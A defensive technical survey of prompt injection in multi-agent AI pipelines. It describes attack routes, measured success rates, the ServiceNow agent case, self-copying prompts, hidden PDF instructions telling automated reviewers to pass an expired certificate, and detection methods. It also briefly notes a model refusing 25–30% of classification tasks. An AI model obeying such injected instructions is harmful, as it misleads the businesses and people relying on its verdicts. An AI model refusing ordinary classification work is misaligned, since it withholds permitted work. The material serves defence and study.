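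Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, suggest drawing two diagrams of such a system. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other shows where information came from and where it can flow. In the certificate pipeline, the authority to pay runs from the manufacturer to the payment component, and the supplier doesn't appear in that diagram. But information runs from the supplier's file through the reader, the extractor and the verifier to the payment component, so a designer who draws only the first diagram will see nothing wrong. Surapani and colleagues want the system to consult both diagrams before a component acts, checking what the component may do and whether the content that prompted the action is allowed to prompt it.

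Language models make the problem worse than it was for compilers. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the failure depends on the receiving agent treating an upstream request as approved, and developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A permission check that covers only the agent will therefore allow the action.

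### What a filter at the entrance misses

The most obvious place for a filter is where the supplier's files enter the pipeline. A filter there checks each file once, in its original wording. It doesn't check the reader's output, the extractor's claim or the verdict. It also misses material that a component fetches later, such as the registry entry that the verifier looks up, because that material doesn't pass through the entry point.

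Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states this as a theorem. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination between agents, and argues that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. The argument depends largely on the attack being localised. An entrance filter has one chance to catch the sentence in the certificate, because that sentence is present at the entrance before it spreads, but an instruction that first appears in a registry entry or in a message between agents never passes through that filter.

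Filters at the start of the chain are still worth having because blocking an injection early protects every later component, but it is a mistake to assume that everything past them is free of injections.

### Fourteen attack routes in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how well injections work at different points in a system. They built six agents that analyse financial documents together under an orchestrator, a component that hands out tasks and combines the results. They identified 14 attack routes, sorted them into four groups, and tried 50 payloads (injected texts) on each route.

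| Where the injection enters | Attack routes | Payloads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 150 | 19% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 200 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 200 | 31% |
| The orchestrator | 3 | 150 | 28% |

The average over all 700 payloads is 31.2%, which agrees with the overall rate that Paul and Nandy report. They also found that four of the six agents (67%) could be made to act outside their role at least once, despite instructions against it in the system prompts.

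Attacks through user input, which designers usually guard first, succeeded least often. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded more than twice as often. A likely reason is that an agent calls a tool to get an answer it needs, so it treats the output as something to use. The certificate's text reaches the extractor in much the same way. The extractor then sends its claim to the verifier as a message between agents, and almost a third of the attacks through such messages succeeded.

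#### Four defences

Paul and Nandy then tested four defences. Each of them acts mainly on one kind of attack:

| Defence | What it does | Attack it reduced | Reported effect | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message signing with provenance tracking | Shows which agent sent a message and records where its content came from | Injection between agents | 91% reduction | 31% to about 2.8% |
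| Boundary check | Cleans inputs and outputs where they enter or leave an agent | Injection through tool outputs | 78% reduction | 43% to 9.5% |
| Tool access by role | Lets each agent call only the tools its role requires | Gaining extra privileges | Eliminated | No separate rate |
| Anomaly detection | Looks for unusual patterns in the messages between agents | Attacks through the orchestrator | 84% caught | 28% to about 4.5% |

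The two figures marked "about" follow from the reported reductions, and the last assumes that the system stops every attack it catches.

The boundary check removed more than three-quarters of the successful injections through tool outputs but left injection between agents unchanged at 31%, even though messages between agents also cross the boundaries it checks. This may be because an instruction stands out in a retrieved document, whereas messages between agents are normally requests to do something, so a harmful request looks like the rest. A manufacturer that tested this defence only with tampered certificates would conclude that it worked well and would not discover that it failed to reduce injection between agents.

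Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences in place. However, weighting the four groups in their table by number of routes, as for the 31.2% figure, gives about 3.2%. The difference is seven attempts in 700 and does not change the main finding.

#### How far the figures carry

As an estimate of the typical risk without defences, 31.2% is probably too high. The study's rates are the highest among three models, all from 2024. Newer models may resist better, though the INFUSE results for GPT-5 show that they don't always.

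The fixed payloads, by contrast, may make the defended system look safer than it is. No attacker looked at how the defences reacted and tried again, so the 4.2% rate describes attackers who don't adapt. A supplier with money at stake might adapt, and the defences could then help much less than the fall from 31.2% to 4.2% suggests.

If each upload independently had the measured 4.2% chance of success, a supplier who made 17 uploads would have slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that failed once may fail every time, but a little evidence suggests that repetition helps. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test on a root agent that coordinated sub-agents through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. One prompt obtained the protected information in none of five trials, but succeeded in three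 of five when the experimenters repeated it up to 15 times per trial. Five trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that the pipeline should limit how often a supplier can resubmit a rejected certificate.

### What a signature proves

An agent signs a message by using a secret key to compute a short code from the message's contents. The receiver checks that the code matches both the message and the agent. If someone without the key forges a message from the claim extractor, or changes a word in a real one, the check fails.

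Signing messages stops an outsider from impersonating a component, but it doesn't help when the component itself has followed an injection. In step 2 of the example, the real extractor wrote the false claim, so it would sign the claim with its real key and the verifier would find the signature valid. The verifier would likewise sign its mistaken verdict of "supported". Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a four-agent pipeline and wrote in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* that a signature establishes "provenance, not permission".

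Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction in more general terms. Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation determines whether the sender may take this action for this person. They call authentication necessary but insufficient. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes a further requirement, that the authority behind every step be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant. This would expose an agent that had invented its authority, but the certificate case would pass the check because the manufacturer did authorise payments on a favourable verdict.

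Paul and Nandy tested signing together with provenance tracking, so their 91% reduction doesn't show how much each contributed. Signing alone should stop forged and altered messages, but not harmful messages written by a misled agent. If most of the payloads between agents were forgeries, signing could account for nearly all of the reduction, and the certificate pipeline would benefit much less.

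Provenance tracking could protect the manufacturer better. Code in the pipeline can label the supplier's file and carry the label over to anything a model derives from the file, including the claim and the verdict. The payment component would then receive "supported, based only on material from the supplier", and the manufacturer could require a second source for large payments. The code has to write the label because, if the extractor wrote it, an injection could change it along with the rest of the extractor's output.

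### A ten-agent pipeline with reviewers

Many designers add reviewing agents, hoping that one will catch what an earlier agent missed. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a pipeline with ten agents in five layers, including a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. They ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, which are more recent than the models in Paul and Nandy's study. Without an attack, the pipeline got 80% of its tasks right.

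| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | It passed at least two hops without any agent flagging it | 61–72% |
| False plans and forged verdicts from the reviewer and critic | The orchestrator committed to the result without verifying it | 79–83% |
| False signals that the work was complete | The agents followed less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
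| Impostor agents in place of real ones | Later agents accepted the impostor's output and passed it on | 76–78% |

A hop is a message passing from one agent to the next. Injected content and forged verdicts typically travelled four to six hops, across most of the pipeline. The reviewing agents read the corrupted material but mostly let it pass. The pipeline's best recovery rate for any model and attack was 22%, and for injected content the rate was below 10% with all three models.

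The study calls prompt injection the most effective attack, but it ranks last of the four by the study's own figures. Neither ranking means much because each attack had a different test for success. Passing two hops unflagged is a weaker result than changing a verdict, so the 61–72% isn't comparable to Paul and Nandy's 31% for messages between agents.

The false completion signals matter most for a verifier. They travelled fewer than two hops because the orchestrator treated the work as done and never called the remaining agents. If a model in the manufacturer's pipeline decided whether verification was necessary, an injection could cause it to skip verification by falsely indicating that the certificate had already passed. There would then be no verification request for a security check to examine. An injection cannot bypass verification this way if ordinary code always calls the verifier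 and the payment component requires a fresh verdict before it acts.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the pipeline's structure and hardly at all on the model, citing success rates that differed by at most 0.07 between models but by 0.25 between attacks. The first figure doesn't fit the range of 61–72% given for injection, a gap of 0.11. The second compares attacks that had different tests for success, so part of the difference comes from the tests. Their equation for the chance of success has no term for the model, but it gives the chance that a message between agents will break a rule, and that may still depend on the model because the models write those messages. The INFUSE results varied widely between models, so the choice of model can matter. The safer reading is that three good models were all easy to attack in a pipeline without checks between agents, and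 that a manufacturer can't fix such a pipeline just by buying a better model.

### Prompts that copy themselves

In the certificate example, the injected sentence needs to survive only a few steps. An early study, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), showed that an injection can also make each agent copy it to the next, like a computer virus. The study used chains in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and the later ones summarised, edited or rewrote the result. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

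Self-copying mattered most when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation. Injections that didn't copy themselves rarely affected more than two agents, while self-copying ones could continue down the chain. The success rate of self-copying injections was still about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history, because the attack ended if any one agent failed to pass the injection on. Limiting what each component sees is therefore a modest defence. In the extreme case, the manufacturer's payment component receives only one word, so it can't pass on a copied prompt.

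GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks better overall than the stronger model, GPT-4o, because it more often made mistakes in carrying them out, such as copying the prompt incompletely. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored them, and when it followed them, it did so more accurately. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the mechanism could recur in any model that is better at following instructions than at judging who they come from.

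Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. With ten agents, the prompt reached all of them in fewer than five turns on average. With 50 agents, it took about 11. However, when the agents' memory system rated the prompt as unimportant, the prompt disappeared after about three turns.

Lee and Tiwari's proposed defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent knows it didn't come from the user. Used alone, it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%, which is unsurprising because the tag is just more text in the same sequence. Another defence, which marks text with a special symbol to separate user messages from agent messages, stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari revised theirs, after which 76% of attempts succeeded. A study with fixed payloads, such as Paul and Nandy's,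 would have recorded only the first result. Combining tagging and marking stopped every attack, but the attacks were written by hand, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones can defeat such defences.

An injection does not always spread. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* reports that attempts to extract a secret from several agents in a group chat mostly failed. Once, an agent revealed the secret in the conversation, but the two others didn't repeat it. These agents had instructions to protect the secret. An agent whose task is to pass on what it has read, like the document reader, has no comparable reason to withhold anything.

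### The ServiceNow case

In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a weakness in Now Assist, a product from the business-software company ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, discovered it and published a detailed account of his tests.

Now Assist agents can find and call other agents for tasks they can't do themselves. In a test with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on throughout, Costello created a user who could open support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and put an injection in the description of one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent could only read and summarise, but it called a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

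The permissions worked as configured. By default, the agents run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, here the administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. Hardy's compiler had the same problem when it used a permission granted by one party to act on a name supplied by another. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send internal data out by email.

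ServiceNow told Costello the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agrees that this isn't a bug in the AI and blames the default configuration, which makes agents discoverable and puts those on the same channel into one team. His account describes a researcher's tests, not an attack on a customer, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. Still, he describes the settings specifically enough for an administrator to check them.

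An injection's route is harder to foresee here than in the certificate pipeline, because Now Assist chose the second agent while the task was running. The manufacturer's developers decided in advance which component would call which, so they can trace a message on a diagram. Costello recommends requiring a person's approval before any agent changes records or sends email, since the attacks worked only when the tools ran without it. He also recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. An injection could still mislead an agent in such a team, but that agent could call only a few others, and the agent that categorises tickets could not call one that changes them.

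## Checking the text of a request

A security check on the text of a verification request has five steps. It recovers the text that the verifier will receive, validates each field, applies pattern rules, runs a detector on the untrusted fields, and combines the results into a decision. Ordinary code can do all of this except the detection, which usually needs a language model.

### Recovering the text

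The check has to read the same text as the verifier, which is difficult to ensure with PDFs. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) constructed 25 kinds of mismatch between what a PDF displays and what software extracts from it. They tested these on 16 PDF-processing systems and seven commercial AI services, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. Vulnerability depended mainly on the software that converted the PDF to text, so the same model could receive different text through an API than through a chat website.

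If the check and the verifier use different extractors, the check may approve text that the verifier never receives. The manufacturer can avoid this by extracting the text once and giving the same string to both. If it uploads the PDF to a vendor's service instead, it can't be sure what text the model receives.

The check also needs the original file, because plain text doesn't show which passages were hidden. The detector in *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) combines the extracted text with counts of off-page text, white text and tiny type.

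Next, code normalises the text by replacing look-alike characters with one standard form. Otherwise, a rule that matches a particular word will miss it when a Cyrillic letter has replaced a Latin one. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes a typical sequence of replacing look-alike letters from a table, simplifying quotation marks and dashes, stripping accents, removing invisible formatting characters and collapsing repeated spaces. The table is necessary because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, treats look-alike Cyrillic and Latin letters as unrelated, so its own normalisation leaves both unchanged.

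Normalisation can damage legitimate text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that removing every zero-width character breaks Indic scripts and some emoji. Normalising a copy and keeping the original is safer. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions, logging every character that normalisation drops or changes, and raising an alert if it removes control or formatting characters. The log also helps with look-alike letters. A single Cyrillic letter inside an English word is suspicious, whereas Cyrillic throughout a Bulgarian certificate is normal.

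The check must also decode whatever the verifier could decode. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner that caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and HTML comments but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. One encoding can contain another, so the paper recommends decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result each time. *Reverse CAPTCHA* found that models mostly ignored invisible Unicode until they had tools to decode it, so requests to a verifier that can run code need a more thorough check.

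Finally, the check compares the extracted text with the visible page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a program that does this as follows:

1. It splits the document into blocks and marks passages that resemble known injections.
2. For each block with a marked passage, it makes an image of that part of the page.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the image to find out which words are visible.
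4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but not in the OCR result.
5. It reports a passage only if it is both marked and missing from the image.

A security paper that quotes an injection passes the check because the quotation is visible. The few false alarms came from OCR errors, such as those on non-English letters and very small type. The program took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, which is slow for a web page but probably acceptable for a payment.

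Comparing only suspicious passages isn't enough for a certificate. Some of Liu and Ming's mismatches involve no hidden text. For example, a font's character table can make the page show one word while the extractor returns another. A certificate could display 2025 while the extractor returns 2027, and PhantomLint would not compare the two dates because neither resembles an injection. Certificates are short, so the manufacturer can compare the whole page, though this would still miss an instruction in ordinary black type.

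### Validating the fields

A schema specifies the type, permitted values and length of each field, and code rejects any request that doesn't conform. The certificate request could have these rules:

| Field | Rule | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A certificate number in a known format and an expiry date | A wrong number or date |
| Evidence | Text up to a fixed length | Any instruction that fits |
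| Criteria | An exact match with the developers' stored copy | A mistake in the stored copy |
| Source | An account number from the manufacturer's database, a file identifier that code generates, and a time | A file from a compromised account |

Restricting what each field can contain helps most with the claim. An injection can make the claim extractor copy an instruction into any sentence it writes. Designers can prevent this by letting the extractor return only a number and a date, which code then inserts into a fixed sentence for the verifier. An injection could still make the extractor return 2027 as the expiry year of a certificate that has already expired, but the claim could no longer carry an instruction to the next component. Replacing the supplier's file name with a generated identifier likewise keeps instructions out of the source field.

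The evidence field has to accept free text because the verifier's task is to read it. A length limit restricts how much an attacker can write, but an effective instruction may be only one sentence long. The remaining steps therefore focus on the evidence.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule is usually a regular expression, a formula describing a set of strings. It might match any verb from one list that occurs within five words of a noun from another. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) has rules for commands to disregard the model's instructions, attempts to give it a new role, and requests to reveal its prompt. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also look for fake system messages. They break their score down by mechanism so that an operator can see why the detector flagged a text.

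*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses a pattern to find lines that begin like a system or user message and puts a marker in front of them to make the model treat them as quoted material. Like the tags that Lee and Tiwari tested between agents, the marker is just text in the same sequence, and the model may ignore it.

Rules written for chatbots are poorly suited to a verifier, because a supplier who wants the answer "supported" doesn't need to reveal the prompt or give the model a new role. The manufacturer should add its own rules, such as one that matches text where a permitted verdict appears near a word for an automated reader or reviewer.

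Regular expressions are fast, and it is easy to see which rule matched. But they miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) explains. Munirathinam's rules caught most explicit overrides but fewer than half of the subtler instructions. Comparing the text's meaning with a store of past attacks catches paraphrases of those attacks, but not new kinds of attack. Munirathinam also adapts a method biologists use to align genetic sequences. It lines up the text with a known attack, counting synonyms as partial matches and extra words as gaps.

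Rules also match harmless text. For example, a renewed certificate may contain an instruction to disregard all previous versions, which is close to the wording of a classic injection.

### Three kinds of detector

A detector uses a model trained on examples to label or score a text. The check runs the detector on each untrusted field separately, so that the result identifies the field and a long certificate can't mask a short injection in another field. It should also run the detector on the request with its fields joined, since an attacker can split an instruction between fields. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* only partly caught identifiers split in this way.

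There are three main kinds of detector. The prices below come from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on web pages.

| | Small trained classifier | Prompted general model | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The text, in short windows | The text and a written policy | Numbers from inside a model that reads the text |
| Training data | Labelled clean and attacked texts | None specific to the task, though the policy may contain examples | Labelled texts, passed through the model |
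| Output | A score | A label and an explanation | A probability |
| Cost | About $0.18 per 1,000 pages | About $19 to $181 per 1,000 pages for frontier models | Very little if the model has to read the text anyway |

#### A small trained classifier

BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, that Chen and colleagues built at the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University. Each has 0.8 billion parameters, which is tiny for a language model. They trained the text detector on 29,500 pairs of web pages, most of them containing injections found on real websites. It cuts a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each window and uses the highest score for the whole page:

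s(x) = max f(w), taken over all windows w of page x

The detector flags the page if s(x), the highest score of any window, exceeds a threshold that Chen and colleagues set in advance on separate examples. Because only the highest score counts, an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless paragraphs. But a long clean document has more windows, and each could cause a false alarm. The detector also doesn't receive the verifier's criteria, so it can't compare an instruction with the particular task and has to rely on what injections usually look like.

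*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising text only when its AI-text detector was in use worked better than normalising the training data too, which removed the disguised examples from which the detector could learn. The same may hold for detecting injections, though the paper didn't test this.

#### A prompted general model

The simplest detector to build is a general language model instructed to look for injections. Chen and colleagues gave several models a policy that defines prompt injection, includes an example, and tells the model to prefer the label "safe" unless malicious intent is clear. The model must return only a 0 or 1 and an explanation, in a strict format, so that code can reject malformed answers. The pipeline also needs a rule for refusals, since Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages it was given.

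The prices in the table are roughly 100 to 1,000 times the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard. Like the verifier, the detector is vulnerable to injection. But the manufacturer can change the policy without training anything and can include the verifier's criteria. Chen and colleagues withheld the user's task from their models, so their results don't show how much that context would help.

Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, split the check among three model calls, using one to argue that the text is an injection, another to argue that it is harmless, and a third to decide. With the three small models they tested, this generally caused fewer false alarms than asking one model directly, but it usually missed more attacks. They note that such detectors can take several seconds on a local computer, while one small classifier they cite takes about 0.02 seconds.

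#### A probe inside the model

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses the activations for the last token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed everything before it. The probe is a logistic regression, which in its usual form calculates

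p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their products, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is malicious. Training sets w and b. Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, which cover jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections.

If the manufacturer runs an open model as its verifier, the model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only a short calculation. If it rents a model through an ordinary API, it can't see the activations. It could run a separate open model for the probe, but would have to pay for that model to process every request. Choosing where to probe is also difficult, because no combination of layer and token that Fomin tried was best for every dataset.

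### Instructions that belong in the document

All three kinds of detector have to tell injections from the legitimate instructions in clean documents. The difference depends on whom an instruction addresses and whether following it belongs to the reader's task:

| Text in the supplier's file | Whom it addresses | Relation to the verifier's task | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sign here" | The certificate holder | None | Clean |
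| A note to consult an annex about the period of validity | Any reader | Helps to apply the criteria | Clean |
| An attack quoted in an attached security report | Nobody, since it is an example | None | Clean |
| A request that automated reviewers report the certificate as valid | The verifier | Conflicts with the criteria | Injection |
| A list of what a reviewer should check, written to favour the supplier | Any reviewer | Appears to help but replaces the criteria | Injection |

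A checker can't judge text by its addressee alone. In Howard's quiz experiment, both assistants solved the extra algebra problem, which didn't mention AI. But some hidden prompts that conference organisers planted in papers addressed AI reviewers for an honest purpose.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sorts text into three classes by comparing it with the higher-priority instruction, which for the verifier would be its criteria. A misaligned instruction attempts to override the task, an aligned instruction is consistent with it, and a non-instruction does neither. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar tool, which returns advice to use the active voice. A detector that looks for any instruction would flag this advice, even though giving it is the tool's purpose.

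AlignSentinel makes the comparison using attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes a later one. It collects the attention values between each token in the text and each token in the higher-priority instruction, across all the model's layers and heads (parallel units within a layer). It combines these values into a fixed-length summary, which a classifier uses to assign a probability to each class. Attention values between a text and the higher-priority instruction tend to be lower when the text is misaligned. Like a probe, this method requires access to a model's internals.

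A detector trained to separate three classes worked better than one trained only to tell misaligned texts from everything else. Jia and colleagues suggest that labelling aligned and misaligned instructions separately helps because the two can use similar wording. But they had GPT-4o write the examples, in which the misaligned instructions deliberately oppose the task. The last row of the table is harder because a biased checklist appears to support the criteria. A detector trained on plainer conflicts may well classify it as aligned.

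### Training on pairs of pages

A detector can score well in tests without learning any of these distinctions. In Fomin's collection, six datasets contain only malicious texts and five contain only benign ones. A detector that recognises the style of one of these datasets can therefore label its texts correctly without detecting an attack. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from features of the activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

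Chen and colleagues address this by giving every attacked page a clean twin, which has the same topic, layout and harmless instructions but no injection. BrowseSafe-Guard learns from both pages together by minimising this loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are:

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean twin.
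- f(x) is the detector's score for page x, before conversion to a probability. A positive score means that an injection is more likely than not.
- BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty for a score that disagrees with the correct label, which is 1 for attacked and 0 for clean. BCE(f, 1) equals ln(1 + e^−f), and BCE(f, 0) equals ln(1 + e^f).
- Softplus(z) equals ln(1 + e^z). It is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large.
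- m is the margin by which the attacked page should outscore its twin, set to 0.5 for the text detector.
- λ is the weight of the ranking term, set to 0.75 for the text detector.

The part in square brackets trains the detector to classify each page on its own, as it must do in use. The last term penalises it unless the attacked page scores well above the clean one. Suppose the attacked page scores 2 and the twin's score varies:

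| Score of clean twin | Classification part | Ranking part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

In the top row, the detector may be reacting to a "sign here" button that is on both pages. Raising the score for that button raises f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) together, which leaves the ranking part unchanged. The detector can reduce the ranking part only by responding to the injection, which is the only difference between the pages.

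This doesn't quite teach the detector to recognise a harmful instruction. The clean twin has nothing in place of the injection, so the detector might learn to flag any sentence that seems out of place. Thienpreecha and Subramanian guard against a related shortcut in PDFs, where creating the attacked file can leave traces. They test their detector on matched harmless files made from the same base documents. They report that a model using only the text scored perfectly but failed their audits for shortcuts.

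The manufacturer could make its own pairs from old certificates. One version would contain an injection, and the other would contain a legitimate instruction, such as a note about the annex, of similar length and in the same place. The detector would then have to learn the difference between the two instructions.

### Combining the results

The simplest way to combine the steps is to stop a request whenever any of them flags it, but the false alarms add up. If four independent tests each wrongly flagged 1% of clean requests, almost 4% of clean requests would be stopped. Requiring at least two tests to flag a request would reduce that to about 0.06%, but an attack that only one test can detect would pass. For example, PhantomLint requires a passage to be both suspicious and hidden, so it misses visible injections.

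A detector's score also needs a threshold. Akinrele and Gowda stress that a detector can score attacks higher than clean texts on average and still miss many of them at a threshold strict enough for practical use. The scores should also be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the texts given a probability of 0.8 are injections. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the manufacturer should set its threshold using its own past certificates instead of using the one supplied with the detector.

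Uncertain cases can go to a costlier model or a person. If 5% of 1,000 documents went from BrowseSafe-Guard to the most expensive model in the comparison, the total would be about $9 instead of $181, at web-page prices. The manufacturer might adopt these rules:

1. Reject a request that fails the schema.
2. Hold a request if a passage is both hidden and suspicious, or if the detector's probability is at least 0.8.
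3. Refer a request to a person if a date or number differs between the extracted text and the visible page, or if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8.
4. Let everything else through, but record any rule that matched.

Ordinary code should apply these rules, so that text in the certificate can influence the decision only through the test results. The code can also take a supplier's history into account. Munirathinam's software tracks whether texts from one source repeatedly score just below the threshold. In one test, after ten such texts, it blocked a later text that would normally have passed.

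### Two certificates

The table shows how the check handles two certificates, using invented probabilities. The clean certificate is valid until 2027. It includes instructions on where the holder should sign, a reference to an annex, a note to disregard earlier versions, and a logo with an invisible label for screen readers. The suspicious certificate expired in 2025. It contains a sentence in white type, with two Cyrillic look-alike letters, instructing automated reviewers to treat the certificate as valid until 2027. The claim extractor has followed that instruction.

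| Step | Clean certificate | Suspicious certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the text | The logo's label is missing from the visible page, but it is only a company name | Normalisation changes two letters, and a whole sentence containing the date 2027 is missing from the visible page |
| Validate the fields | Passes | Passes, because 2027 is a permitted date even though it is wrong |
| Apply pattern rules | One match, on the request to disregard earlier versions | One match, on a verdict next to a word for automated reviewers |
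| Run the detector | Probability 0.12 | Probability 0.94 |
| Decide | Let through, with the match recorded | Hold, because the passage is hidden and suspicious and the probability is above 0.8 |

If the supplier had printed the same sentence in black type, the comparison with the visible page would have found nothing wrong, but the probability of 0.94 would still have been enough to hold the request. If the black-type sentence had also been politer, matched no rule and scored 0.25, the request would have gone through to the verifier.

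## Checking how the verifier responds to a request

The politely worded instruction at the end of the last example passed every test of the text, but it could still change the verdict. Some checks test for that effect by running a model on the suspect text under altered conditions and comparing the outputs, so they don't depend on recognising how the attacker phrased the instruction.

### Counterfactual evaluation

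Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, consider a verifier that grades answers to questions. It receives the question q, the submitted answer â and the true answer a, and returns 1 for a correct submission or 0 for a wrong one. The attacker knows the question but not the true answer. A blind attack is a way of writing submissions from the question alone such that, for every question,

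V(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â

where V is the verdict and ⊥ means "is independent of". In other words, with the question and the submission fixed, changing the true answer makes no difference to the verdict. An honest correct answer behaves differently, because it stops being correct when the true answer changes.

The check runs the verifier once with the true answer and once with an unrelated false one, such as "Penguin":

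| True-answer run | False-answer run | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Correct answer |
| 1 | 1 | Attack |
| 0 | Either | Wrong answer |

One question in the experiment asks which city held the 2002 Winter Olympics. If the verifier responds as the method intends, the check sorts three submissions as follows:

| Submission | With "Salt Lake City" | With "Penguin" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Salt Lake City | 1 | 0 | Correct answer |
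| "Denver" | 0 | Not needed | Wrong answer |
| The same question in different words | 1 | 1 | Attack |

A strict test of independence would need many different true answers and repeated runs. One run with the true answer and one with a false answer is a reasonable shortcut if an attack is nearly always approved, but it works less well if the attack is unreliable. If each run independently approved the submission with probability p, the check would accept it as correct with probability p(1 − p), which is about 1% when p is 0.99 but 24% when p is 0.6. Using three false answers, and treating approval against any of them as a sign of an attack, would reduce the 24% to about 4%. Liu, Kondo and colleagues also suggest using several false answers, though mainly because a single one might happen to resemble the true answer.

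### Results on 600 questions

The experiment used 100 questions from each of six datasets, covering topics including school mathematics, trivia, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. Seven models graded all 1,800 submissions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results apply to an older generation of verifiers. The counts below are out of 600.

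| Verifier | Attacks approved with one run | Attacks approved with both runs | Correct answers flagged as attacks | Attack-detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 19 | 95.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 481 | 15 | 28 | 85.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 17 | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 375 | 52.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 80 | 46.0% |

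With only the true-answer run, o1 approved 99.8% of the attacks. With both runs, it approved one attack in 600 and raised no false alarms on correct answers.

F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged submissions that really are attacks, with the true-positive rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is a slightly unfair measure here because it counts an attack as missed when the verifier rejects it as a wrong answer, even though the attack does no harm. Gemma rejected 119 attacks this way and approved only 15, so its F1 of 85.2% makes it look worse than it is.

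Llama 3.1 8B failed for a different reason. It flagged 451 of the 600 attacks, but it also flagged 375 correct answers and 294 wrong ones. With one run, it had approved 502 of the 600 wrong answers. Two approvals are weak evidence about a submission when the verifier approves almost everything, so this method needs a verifier that already does its ordinary task well.

### What the attacks were

Each attack was the original question in slightly different words, with no hidden commands, and the verifier was supposed to mistake it for an answer. Liu, Kondo and colleagues chose this attack because their early experiments suggested that modern models are fairly resistant to direct commands, though they give no figures for this. Torrielli and colleagues tested hidden instructions on AI reviewers and found that they usually worked, so resistance in one grading task is weak evidence of resistance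 in another.

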